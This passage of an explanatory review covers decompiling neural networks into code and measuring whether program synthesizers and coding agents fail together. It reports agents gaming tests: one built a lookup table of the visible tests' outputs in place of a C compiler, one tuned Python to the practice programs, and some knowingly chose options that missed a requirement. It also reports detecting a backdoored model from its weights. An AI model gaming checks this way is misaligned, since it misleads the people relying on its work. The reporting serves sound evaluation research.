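- A closing bracket may follow if there are more opening than closing brackets.
- The string may end if the two are equal.

There is exactly one marker, so dividing another symbol's share by the marker's share gives that symbol's count. After the marker and "(()", the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 2/4 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing brackets. The opening and closing shares differ by 1/4, the same as the marker's share, so one bracket is still open. Either bracket may come next, but the string may not end.

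This program matches its network on 99 percent of inputs, but the rules don't appear in the code. The function in the second line is still a small neural network because no primitive fitted it. The researchers inferred its rules from its outputs on sample inputs. Unreplaced functions like this one are common in the published programs, where primitives replaced only 34 percent of select operations, 30 percent of project operations and 19 percent of MLP operations. A reviewer can therefore read the structure of such a program but still has to test the functions inside it.

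### Which transformers decompile

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150. Whether a network still worked on the longer inputs largely determined whether they could decompile it.

| | Networks that generalized to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Networks that did not generalize | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
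| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The eight successful algorithmic tasks include sorting, counting and several kinds of copying. The three failures are parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. The addition network got only half of the sums right at the lengths it trained on, and none at the longest lengths. MIPS extracted an exact adder from a recurrent network, so whether distillation works on a task can depend on the network.

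The researchers' explanation is that a network that generalizes has often learned a short program, while one that doesn't relies on a messy set of heuristics. Six networks allowed a closer test because they were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 symbols but failed on longer ones. When the program only had to match the network on short inputs, decompilation worked for three of the six. It still failed completely for the other three, even though they gave the right answers on short inputs.

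However, a network that generalizes cannot always be decompiled. For five of the formal languages, the network handled long inputs but depended on nonlinear layer normalization. One of these was the language of brackets nested up to three deep, although the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve. Results also varied with the random seed. Of ten networks trained on one of the copying tasks, all generalized but only seven could be decompiled. For counting, only one network in ten generalized.

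The 90 percent threshold is also low for software that people rely on, and it applies before the primitives are inserted. After that, one counting program matched its network on 86 percent of inputs, and a program for three interleaved majority votes matched on 80 percent. The sorting program sorts 90 percent of lists correctly. These programs are good evidence about how the networks work, but most would need repair before they could replace ordinary code.

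### Attention heads as Python

Language models can be used on much larger networks, but so far only to explain parts of them. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) studied the attention heads of four language models, the largest of which was Llama-3B, with about three billion parameters. For each head, they recorded its attention weights on simple stories and put a summary of the strongest ones into a prompt. The prompt asked a language model, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, for a Python function that predicts the weights from the text alone. The model could revise its function once after seeing where the predictions were best and worst. The final library contained 1,664 programs, one for each head, and cost about $150.

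A program's score is the overlap between the actual weights A and the predicted weights Â:

overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

If a head splits its attention 0.8 to 0.2 between two words and the program predicts 0.6 to 0.4, the overlap is 0.8 / 1.2, or 67 percent. The paper's main text gives average overlaps of 69 percent for GPT-2, 74 percent for TinyLlama (a model with 1.1 billion parameters) and 79 percent for Llama-3B. An appendix gives lower averages for GPT-2 (61 percent) and TinyLlama (67 percent). Overlap was lower for the fourth model, BERT, because its heads attend to later words as well as earlier ones, which makes their patterns harder to predict.

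These averages use the best program in the library for each head. For 95.8 percent of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 percent in TinyLlama, a different program did better than the one the language model had written for that head. The programs written for specific heads averaged only 46 percent for GPT-2 and 28 percent for TinyLlama. The language model was thus much better at producing a varied library of plausible patterns than at explaining a particular head, and much of the accuracy came from scoring the whole library against real attention weights.

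Hayes and colleagues also ran the language models with programs in place of some heads' attention weights, starting with the heads that the programs matched best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by an average of as little as 16 percent. Scores on multiple-choice questions held up until 30 to 40 percent of the heads were replaced.

The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence than it looks, because many heads put nearly all their weight on the first word and contribute little. Deleting heads did about as well as replacing them with programs until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were gone. On perplexity, a more sensitive test, programs beat deletion at every level in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, but in TinyLlama only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. The programs therefore capture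 some of what many heads do, but they describe only where a head gets its information, and the rest of the network still does all the other computation.

### Turning a Breakout network back into code

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of a small neural network directly, without training it. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a study from the Alan Turing Institute. They also tried the reverse, giving Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the 20,486 weights of a network that Astra had written to play Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. They asked each model for an equivalent Python program, and also supplied the game's rules and source code. The models could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network or simulate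 the game.

Each model finished in about six minutes or less, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The network and the two programs each averaged 502.9 points over 1,000 games. The programs calculate where the ball will land and move the paddle there, without using the position of the bricks. Even without a description of the game, both models wrote programs that reproduced the network's outputs in every board situation.

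The fidelity is impressive, but the network was unusually easy to decompile. A language model had designed it around explicit rules, so there was already a program to recover. Only about 4 percent of its weights are nonzero, and many of those are so large that its units work like on-off switches. By contrast, nearly all the weights in a Breakout network trained by reinforcement learning are nonzero, with a median magnitude of 0.08. Language models produced all four networks that Goworek and colleagues decompiled.

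Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, asked language models to design networks for 20 unpublished games and found the same pattern. In these networks, 93 percent of the parameters were exactly zero, and 90 percent of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Lehmann describes them as "programs in network form". The Breakout result therefore shows that a language model can reverse this kind of construction, but it is weak evidence about networks that learned from data.

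### Reading trained networks

Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three further games and asked Astra what each network did. Astra reliably identified where things were on the board, which a simple heatmap of the first layer also shows, but it mostly missed how the games worked. In Whac-A-Mole, the player hits a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action, but Astra described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another game, the player is an asteroid that dodges shots from a spaceship. Astra described the movement almost exactly, but it always missed that the ship was firing, and it called the game Frogger in all three runs. Astra had no tools for these tests, which also made them harder than the Breakout decompilation.

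The same team tested whether Astra could identify a poisoned language model by reading weights as plain text. They trained pairs of small models in which one produced gibberish whenever a trigger word appeared. Astra identified the poisoned model in 10 of 10 runs when the poisoning lasted throughout training. When the poisoning came in extra training at the end, Astra succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, and guessing would do at least that well 17 percent of the time. It never found the trigger or described the harmful behaviour. In the ten runs with poisoning throughout training, it mistook some rarely used tokens for the trigger, which would have misled an auditor. It had noticed odd traces in those tokens, but they probably came from the gibberish.

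Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, asked where such explanations come from. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers, each with about 125,000 parameters, but no tools or class names. The model's arithmetic was often accurate. It worked out that one network had stopped training after about three updates, based on some stored variances close to 0.9³, or 0.729, a value that fits the software's default settings.

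Opus 5.5 relied heavily on famous datasets when describing what the networks were for. One network classified satellite images with 99.57 percent accuracy, but Opus 5.5 described it as sorting photos of animals. It correctly linked a feature for dark green to one of the outputs, but called that output "frog" when the class was trees.

The most telling test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of vehicle and animal photos. After Ahmed renumbered the outputs, Opus 5.5 still found the four outputs that belonged together. But it named them by the dataset's usual order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. Most of these tests are single runs on one model, and tracing 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader. A model with tools might do better. Even so, the errors show that a language model can read part of a network correctly and fill in the rest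 from memory.

### Faithful to the network, wrong for the task

Two of the Breakout networks that Goworek and colleagues decompiled came from weaker language models and scored only 14 points and 1 point. The programs extracted from these two networks matched them in every state tested, so they played just as badly.

In *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026), a Claude model wrote the weights of a network meant to give the day of the week for any date, but it misremembered one constant as 4 instead of 5, so every answer was one day off. A program extracted perfectly from this network would reproduce the error, and no comparison between the two would reveal it.

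If a task has one right answer per input, the network gets a share a of inputs right, and the program matches the network on a share m, then the program's accuracy lies between a + m − 1 and 1 − |a − m|. For example, if the network is right 98 percent of the time and the program matches it 90 percent of the time, the program is right between 88 and 92 percent of the time. If the program always matches the network, it is exactly as accurate as the network. More assurance than that requires checking the program against something other than the network, such as independent examples or a formula. Extraction can help with this check, because a wrong constant is easier to spot in a few lines of code than among thousands of weights.

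### When a language model does the extraction

When an algorithm such as Huang and colleagues' extracts a program, errors can come from the training data, the network, the algorithm or its library of primitives, none of which requires a language model. A language model that extracts a program can add its own assumptions, as Opus 5.5 did with the frog. A language model that writes a program directly from an incomplete specification may fill the gaps with the same assumptions. The two programs could then agree because of those assumptions, even though the data supports neither program. This is an inference, since none of these studies measured how often the two methods make the same mistake. Using models from different companies may not solve the problem either. Astra and Opus 5.5 interpreted the Breakout network in the same way, and although they were right, models that interpret networks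 similarly could also make the same mistakes.

Running the extracted program and the network on the same inputs removes much of this risk, provided that the network learned from data. Hayes and colleagues scored programs for attention heads this way and found that most of the intended programs were poor. Errors can still remain on inputs that nobody tests. Suppose an old program wrongly accepts 29 February 1900 as a valid date, its replacement must do the same, and a network trained on the old program's outputs has learned to accept it too. A language model that reads the network might leave out this exception because the real calendar has no such day, and a language model that writes the replacement from a description might leave it out for the same reason. Comparing their two programs would then show no difference. Testing the extracted program against the network on 10,000 random dates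 between 1600 and 2399 would have only about a 3 percent chance of including that day.

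## Measuring whether two synthesizers fail together

Finding out whether two synthesizers share mistakes requires running both on the same tasks and counting the successes and failures. The counts are easy to misread because even unrelated methods tend to fail on the same hard tasks.

### Failed tasks and failed inputs

Failures can coincide at two levels. In a task-level failure, a synthesizer produces no correct program for a task. In an input-level failure, a finished program gives a wrong output on a particular input. The same two synthesizers can fail together often at one level and rarely at the other.

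Suppose two methods each produce a ten-bit adder. One adder is wrong only when the first number is zero, or one pair of inputs in 1,024. The other is wrong only when a carry runs from the lowest column to the highest, also one pair in 1,024. Neither program is correct, so the methods have failed together at the task level. But the two adders never fail on the same input, because a carry can start in the lowest column only if both numbers have a 1 there. Comparing their outputs would therefore expose every error.

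Task-level co-failure matters for running both synthesizers and keeping whatever the checker accepts, while input-level co-failure matters for running two finished programs side by side. A benchmark that records only which tasks each method solved can't show how well the programs would work side by side.

Input-level rates also depend on which inputs a program receives in use. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call the probability distribution over these inputs the demand profile. An adder that mishandles zero would rarely fail on random numbers but would fail often on accounts with many zero entries.

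Co-failures of reliable programs are hard to measure because they are rare. If two programs fail independently, each on one input in 1,000, both fail on one in a million. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99 percent confident that a failure rate is at most one in 1,000. By the same calculation, it would take about 4.6 million tests without a co-failure to be equally confident that the joint failure rate is at most one in a million.

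### The two-by-two table

Suppose methods A and B both attempt T tasks. Each task falls into one of four cells:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | n₁₁ | n₁₀ |
| **A fails** | n₀₁ | n₀₀ |

Let F_A and F_B be the number of tasks on which each method fails. If the failures were independent, B would fail on the same share of A's failures as of all tasks, which is F_B / T. The expected number of co-failures is therefore

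E = F_A F_B / T

The phi coefficient compares the actual table with this expectation on a scale that doesn't depend on the number of tasks:

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(F_A F_B (T − F_A)(T − F_B))

It is zero when n₀₀ equals E, positive when the methods fail together more often than that, and negative when they do so less often.

If a checker can recognise correct programs, a user who already has A gains n₀₁ tasks by adding B, the number that only B solves. This gain depends on how often each method fails as well as on φ. Suppose A fails on 5 of 100 tasks and B on 60. If the failures are independent, φ is zero, but adding B to A gains 2 tasks, while adding A to B gains 57. If B fails on all five tasks that A fails, adding B gains nothing, yet φ is only 0.19, because φ can't reach 1 when one method fails much more often than the other. A low φ is therefore not enough to show that a second method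 is useful.

The same calculation works with test inputs in place of tasks. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) applies it to pairs of programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 problems. It divides the excess of co-failures, n₀₀ − E, by its standard deviation under independence, which gives a score, Z, equal to φ√(T − 1).

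On ordinary inputs, Z averaged 2.04, and about 66 percent of pairs failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, Z averaged 3.39. Part of that increase comes from the number of tests, since each problem had ten ordinary tests but about 21 edge cases, and Z grows with T even when φ stays the same. Converted to φ, the averages are roughly 0.68 and 0.77, so failures coincide more on edge cases, but the increase is proportionally smaller than the increase in Z.

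### MIPS and GPT-4 Turbo

*Opening the AI Black Box* lists which of its 62 tasks MIPS and GPT-4 Turbo each solved, but gives no measure of how far their failures coincide. A recount of the list gives this table, from which the figures below follow:

| | GPT-4 Turbo solved | GPT-4 Turbo failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MIPS solved** | 19 | 13 | 32 |
| **MIPS failed** | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| **Total** | 30 | 32 | 62 |

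If the failures were independent, both methods would be expected to fail on 30 × 32 / 62, or about 15.5 tasks. They both failed on 19. Together they solved 43 tasks, compared with about 46.5 expected under independence. With these failure counts, the number they solved together could have ranged from 32 to 62.

The phi coefficient is (19 × 19 − 13 × 11) / 960, or about +0.23. If the failures were independent, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 7 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to +0.45. Detecting a true correlation of 0.23 reliably would take about 150 separate tasks.

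MIPS and GPT-4 Turbo tended somewhat to fail on the same tasks, but they still complemented each other. GPT-4 Turbo solved 19 of the 32 tasks that MIPS solved (59 percent) and 11 of the 30 that MIPS failed (37 percent).

### Testing the comparison

Four features of the experiment make it hard to draw conclusions about the two methods in general.

The first is that they received different information. For a task with one input list, GPT-4 Turbo received two lists of ten numbers, which amount to a single worked example. One example often isn't enough to determine the rule. To find the parity of the last three bits, for instance, the rule has to cover eight combinations of bits. Only 16 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit lists contain all eight, so GPT-4 Turbo almost always had to guess part of the rule.

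GPT-4 Turbo's results also look partly random. It solved the tasks of adding the last four, five, six and seven numbers, but not the last two or three. It added in base 6, but not in bases 2, 3, 4, 5 or 7. A real limit on its ability would probably follow a more regular pattern. Such randomness pulls φ towards zero, so the tasks that are hard for one synthesizer may overlap more with those that are hard for the other than we would infer from +0.23. Repeating each task with different examples would show how many results change.

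The results also depend on which tasks are included. MIPS would have failed on all the unlearnable tasks that Michaud and colleagues discarded, so including them would have added tasks only to the bottom row of the table. Suppose there were 20 such tasks. Then φ would be −0.03 if GPT-4 Turbo had solved all of them, +0.17 if it had solved half, and +0.38 if it had solved none. Across these cases, adding GPT-4 Turbo to MIPS would solve between 11 and 31 more tasks than MIPS alone.

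The last problem is that many tasks are near-copies of each other. The journal version of *Opening the AI Black Box* reports keeping at most six tasks from any group of similar ones, but six is still a lot in a set of 62. Seven tasks require returning the current element of a list or one from a few steps back, and one of these, the bit shift, differs from another only in restricting its input to bits. Both methods solved all seven. Counting these tasks as one lowers φ to +0.13.

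Grouping the other near-copies removes the correlation altogether. One reasonable grouping is as follows:

- addition in bases 2 to 7
- the four bitwise operations
- parity of some or all of the bits so far, or of the zeros
- sums of the last few numbers
- returning the current or an earlier element
- the most frequent number so far
- alternating bits
- binary division
- running totals with a modulus from 3 to 8
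- the four physics tasks
- the minimum and maximum so far

With the 14 remaining tasks, this makes 25 units. If each unit has equal weight, split evenly among its tasks, φ is −0.06. Another grouping would give a different value, but the sign clearly depends on how many variants of each task the benchmark contains. The 7 percent figure also counts all 62 tasks as separate evidence, so it overstates how much the benchmark shows.

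The experiment therefore shows only that each method solved some tasks that the other missed under the test conditions. It doesn't establish whether the two methods tend to fail on the same tasks.

A fair rerun would give a current coding agent the full training data and tools to analyse it, repeat each task several times, and keep the tasks that the network can't learn. The correlation might then matter less than the agent's success rate. For example, if the agent solved 58 of the 62 tasks, MIPS could solve at most four more.

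### Why independently built programs fail together

Two programs will probably fail together on some inputs even when they have no common source of error. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that variation in difficulty between inputs is enough to cause this.

Imagine all the programs that a population of programmers might write for one specification. Let θ(x) be the proportion that fail on input x, which measures how difficult x is. Now draw two programs at random. Since the draws are independent, the probability that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

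P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. Under independence the answer would be (E[θ])² alone. A variance can't be negative, so on average the programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The two are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

Two methods' failures can be correlated across a set of tasks because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose that each method has a 10 percent chance of failing on each of 50 easy tasks and a 70 percent chance on each of 50 hard ones, and that the methods fail independently on any given task. Each method then fails on 40 tasks on average, and independence across the whole set would predict 16 co-failures. The actual average is 50 × 0.1² + 50 × 0.7² = 25, and φ is about 0.38. If one method fails, the task is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail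 as well.

A positive φ is therefore weak evidence that two methods share a misunderstanding. Testing for that requires comparing tasks or inputs of similar difficulty, as Nogueira and colleagues do in part by separating ordinary inputs from edge cases. But the raw counts are enough to work out how many tasks a second method would add, since a task that both methods fail remains unsolved whatever the cause.

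The effect can be large even when no input is very difficult. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which about 99 percent of inputs cause no failures, and each of the rest causes at most one program in ten to fail. The average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Their figures imply that two such programs would fail together on about 6 inputs in a million, roughly 145 times as often as if their failures were independent. A majority vote would need 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, while under the independence formula, five would be enough.

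The result is an average over many pairs of programs. Two programs from the same population may have no failures in common, so a single pair is poor evidence about the methods that produced them. The model also assumes that both programs come from the same population. Repeated runs of one language model with one prompt fit this assumption well. Programs from different coding agents fit it less closely, but *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) found that they also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

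### How different methods can beat independence

A distilled synthesizer and a language-model synthesizer draw their programs from different populations, and an input that is difficult for one may be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this case. Let a(x) be the probability that a program from method A fails on input x, and b(x) the probability for method B. If the methods work separately, both fail on x with probability a(x)b(x), and the average over inputs is

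P(both fail) = E[ab] = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The covariance measures whether the same inputs are difficult for both methods. If A and B are the same method, it equals the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, so it can't be negative. Different methods can have a negative covariance, which means their programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

For example, suppose inputs are split evenly between two types. Method A fails on 10 percent of the first type and 2 percent of the second, while method B does the reverse. Each method fails on 6 percent of inputs overall.

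| Pair of programs | Calculation | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two from A | ½(0.10²) + ½(0.02²) | 0.52% |
| Independent failures | 0.06² | 0.36% |
| One from A, one from B | ½(0.10 × 0.02) + ½(0.02 × 0.10) | 0.20% |

The covariance between A and B is −0.16 percentage points, the difference between the last two rows. Pairing a program from A with one from B, rather than with another from A, cuts co-failures by more than half, although B is no more accurate than A.

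Using different methods doesn't guarantee a negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller describe a method as a series of decisions and show that different decisions make different behaviour likely. But two methods can differ in most of their decisions and still be likely to fail on the same inputs.

On the MIPS benchmark, MIPS and GPT-4 Turbo both failed on running totals with a modulus from 4 to 8 and on addition in bases 3, 4, 5 and 7, which raises the covariance between their failures. Tasks that only one of them solved lower it. GPT-4 Turbo found the minimum and maximum of the numbers so far, which MIPS did not, while MIPS solved three of the four physics tasks, all of which GPT-4 Turbo failed. Minimum and maximum are simple nonlinear rules, which are a known weakness of MIPS but common in human code. The physics rules are probably hard to guess from one short example, but a network can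 learn them from a lot of data.

The correlation between two methods' failures can change with the mix of tasks. For a programmer choosing a second method, results on tasks like their own are a better guide than the total for a whole benchmark.

### When disagreement helps

An ensemble is a set of models or programs whose outputs a user combines. Researchers often say that an ensemble works better when its members are diverse, that is, when they make different predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) proved an exact formula for this benefit for numerical predictions. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) builds on that formula.

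Suppose m programs predict q₁, …, qₘ, their average is q̄, and the right answer is y. Then

(q̄ − y)² = average of (qᵢ − y)² − average of (qᵢ − q̄)²

The left side is the squared error of the combined prediction. The first term on the right is the average squared error of the programs, and the second, called the ambiguity, measures how much they disagree. The formula follows from writing qᵢ − y as (qᵢ − q̄) + (q̄ − y), squaring it and averaging over the programs. The cross term disappears because the deviations from q̄ add up to zero.

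If the right answer is 10 and two programs predict 8 and 14, their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. Their mean prediction is 11, and each differs from it by 3, so the ambiguity is 9. The squared error of the mean prediction is therefore 10 − 9 = 1.

Because the ambiguity is never negative, the combined prediction is always at least as good as the members are on average, but it can be worse than the best member. If the predictions had been 10 and 14, averaging them would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. More diversity isn't always better, because changing the members to increase disagreement can also increase their errors. In one of Wood and colleagues' experiments, an ensemble of small networks was more diverse than an ensemble of larger ones, but the second did better because its networks were individually more accurate.

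Wood and colleagues also prove a result that supports combining methods of different kinds. For squared error and a family of related measures, combining models of the same kind reduces errors from chance in training, but not systematic error. If the models are of sufficiently different kinds, the combination also has less systematic error than its members have on average. This applies when the user averages predictions in the way that matches the error measure.

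Most programs have to be exactly right, however, so averaging their outputs usually makes no sense. If one date program returns Monday and another returns Wednesday, there is no reason to answer Tuesday. The usual alternative is a majority vote, scored as right or wrong, and disagreement between programs can make the vote less accurate.

Take three programs that answer yes or no on six inputs, each making two errors. Three arrangements of their errors show how much the overlap matters:

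| Where the errors fall | Inputs with disagreement | Errors by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| One program is wrong on each of six inputs | 6 | 0 |
| Two programs are wrong on each of three inputs | 3 | 3 |
| All three programs are wrong on two inputs | 0 | 2 |

The programs disagree more in the second arrangement than in the third, but their vote is less accurate than the vote in the third and less accurate than any one of the programs. Wood and colleagues define the diversity-effect as the average error rate of the members minus the error rate of the ensemble. The diversity-effect is +33 percentage points in the first arrangement, −17 in the second and zero in the third.

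Adding programs to a majority vote doesn't necessarily help. On an input where each program independently has a 60 percent chance of failing, a majority vote of three fails 64.8 percent of the time. Eckhardt and Lee construct a mix of inputs for which seven programs are the best number, because adding programs beyond seven helps on the easier inputs but does more harm on the hard ones.

The outputs alone also can't show whether disagreement is helping. When two programs answer yes and one answers no, a majority vote corrects the third program's error if the right answer is yes, but overrides its correct answer if the right answer is no. Wood and colleagues prove that, under right-or-wrong scoring, the benefit of disagreement depends on the correct answers, whatever rule is used to combine the outputs. They also describe earlier work by Kuncheva and Whitaker, who compared many measures of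 diversity and found that none predicted an ensemble's performance better than the others.

Unlike voting, a strong checker can pick out a correct program even when most programs are wrong. If the checker never errs, adding a second method can't reduce the number of tasks solved, and only tasks where both methods fail remain unsolved. Without a strong checker, the user needs at least some inputs with known answers to estimate whether voting will improve reliability.

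## How language models write programs, and why they share mistakes

Language models can easily write dozens of programs for one task, so researchers can now measure shared failures on a scale that was impractical with human programmers. The results depend on how a model writes a program and what information it has.

### Sampling several programs

A language model writes code one token at a time, where a token is a word, a symbol or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens come up. Two runs with the same prompt can therefore give different programs, and one may be correct when the other is wrong.

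Researchers measure the value of extra attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs is correct. They generate n programs for a task, count the number c that pass the tests, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen programs are wrong. Suppose 3 out of 10 programs are correct, so pass@1 is 30 percent. There are 252 ways to choose five programs from ten, and 21 ways to choose five from the seven wrong ones. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or 92 percent.

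Benchmarks average this figure over many tasks. If a second task has no correct programs among its ten, average pass@1 is 15 percent and average pass@5 is 46 percent. If attempts were independent and each had a 15 percent chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 56 percent of the time. Average pass@5 is lower because attempts at a hard task tend to fail together, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

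Achieving a model's pass@k score in practice also requires someone to recognise the correct program. In *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), fourteen models made eight attempts at each of 26 long engineering tasks. When a hidden grader picked the best attempt at each task, the scores of the seven strongest models rose by 14 to 18 points. An agent has to choose by the attempts' scores on the cases it can see, which gave 52 percent of the possible gain overall and 34 percent on software tasks.

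### Running tests and repairing

An agent can also improve a program after writing it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the agent receives a specification and some tests, writes code, runs the tests and revises until its budget runs out. The simplest version keeps revising one program. Others keep the best program so far, or branch from an earlier high-scoring one.

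This loop is good at removing errors that stop a program from compiling or make it crash. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classified 86,726 programs that failed in these ways, from seven mostly small or older models. Undeclared variables, missing imports and mismatched types were common. A compiler reports mistakes like these immediately, so they matter less for an agent that can run one.

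Repair is less helpful when the tests are weak. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) started with 220 attempted fixes for real software issues, all of which failed tests that a language model had generated. After repair, 22 passed those tests, but 14 of the 22 still failed the hidden tests. Telling the model only whether it had passed, without showing it the tests, reduced this overfitting, but slightly fewer fixes passed the hidden tests.

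### Misread specifications

Many errors begin with something the specification leaves out. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents with six models on 163 bug fixes and new features in real codebases. The agents resolved 31.5 percent of the tasks on average. In 24.5 to 46.0 percent of runs, the main problem was that the agent failed to work out an unstated requirement. In one task, the user reports that a program wrongly strips spaces when it imports tab-separated files. The fix must not change how the program imports comma-separated files, but the report doesn't mention them.

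*ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) removes such details from problems. One problem originally stated that a stack of cards always contains at least one card, and the model solved it. When that sentence was removed, the model wrote an incorrect program without asking for clarification. Agents also misjudge how much of a system a change should affect. In *LoLBench* (2026), which covers long changes to large software systems, this was the largest or joint-largest error in understanding requirements for 27 of 28 agents.

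A model can understand a task correctly and still write incorrect code. *SpecFirst* (2026) has agents write down the required behaviour before they program it. In a sample of 50 failed tests, the specification was right but the code didn't follow it in 52 percent. The specification left out the relevant feature in only 10 percent. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a related failure, in which an agent considers a choice that meets a requirement but settles on one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable.

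Programs probably share some of these errors more often than others. If a description omits a requirement, every model given it lacks the same information. Mistakes in coding a correctly interpreted description can vary more from one program to the next.

### Code fitted to visible tests

Zhao and colleagues measure how much visible tests overstate a program's quality. Their 30 tasks range from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, while the hidden tests combine features in ways that the specification already requires. Nearly every agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. It could join two tables and it could group rows, but it couldn't group by a column that came from a join.

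The most extreme case was a C compiler that only looked up stored outputs in a 2,900-line table. The agent had made the table by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones, but the search kept the table because its visible score was higher. Deliberate tricks like this were rare, and features that failed to work together were much more common.

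Newer models have the same problem. On OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues found that programs and designs scored 18 points lower on hidden cases than on visible ones. One software attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden cases. For example, one model was supposed to speed up a version of Python but instead tuned it to the practice programs. The benchmark excludes tasks that leading agents already do well, so failures are probably less common in everyday programming.

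### The 1986 experiment

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and a majority vote decides each output. Engineers hoped this would catch errors that survive testing. The method works best if the versions fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether they do.

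Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, then ran on a million more inputs. Six versions never failed, and the average version failed 702 times. Two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

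Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds its results. Several checked whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle between them, but overlooked one of the two angles that a straight line can produce. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them.

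### The 2026 repetition with coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original specification. They used 23 models across five agent systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 12 failed to produce the required program, 5 produced one that crashed, and 4 produced one that gave a wrong answer on the 200 screening tests. They ran the other 48 versions on the same million random inputs. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 true-or-false outputs differed from those of a reference program.

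Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates the overlap, because about 85 of the expected 115 are chance overlaps with one version that failed 10,469 times. Without that version, only about 30 co-failures would be expected, but there would still be 429.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many versions instead used the circumcircle, which passes through all three and can be larger.

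For example, a circle of radius 2 centred on (2, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 2.5. If the permitted radius is 2.2, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle gives the wrong answer. The two circles differ only when the triangle has an angle greater than 90 degrees, so the mistake affects only some inputs and can easily go undetected in 200 random tests.

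Ron and colleagues trace the shared failures to parts of the specification that are difficult or ambiguous. The circle condition seems difficult rather than ambiguous, since it has one natural reading and the programs get the geometry wrong. Two conditions about angles are better examples of ambiguity. The specification allows two ways of measuring an angle that agree in exact arithmetic but give different answers in borderline cases because of rounding.

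### What voting buys when nobody knows the best version

Ron and colleagues also took a majority vote in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three versions. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups of three. But 27 of the 48 single versions, including all 11 from Codex, had no failures, so voting would not help someone who knew to pick one of them.

The published counts imply that 18 versions failed on the same 419 inputs, which makes it possible to work out which failures the vote removed:

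| Source of failures | Mean for single versions | Mean for groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| The 419 inputs that 18 versions fail on | 157 | 131 |
| Inputs that only one version fails on | 230 | 0 |

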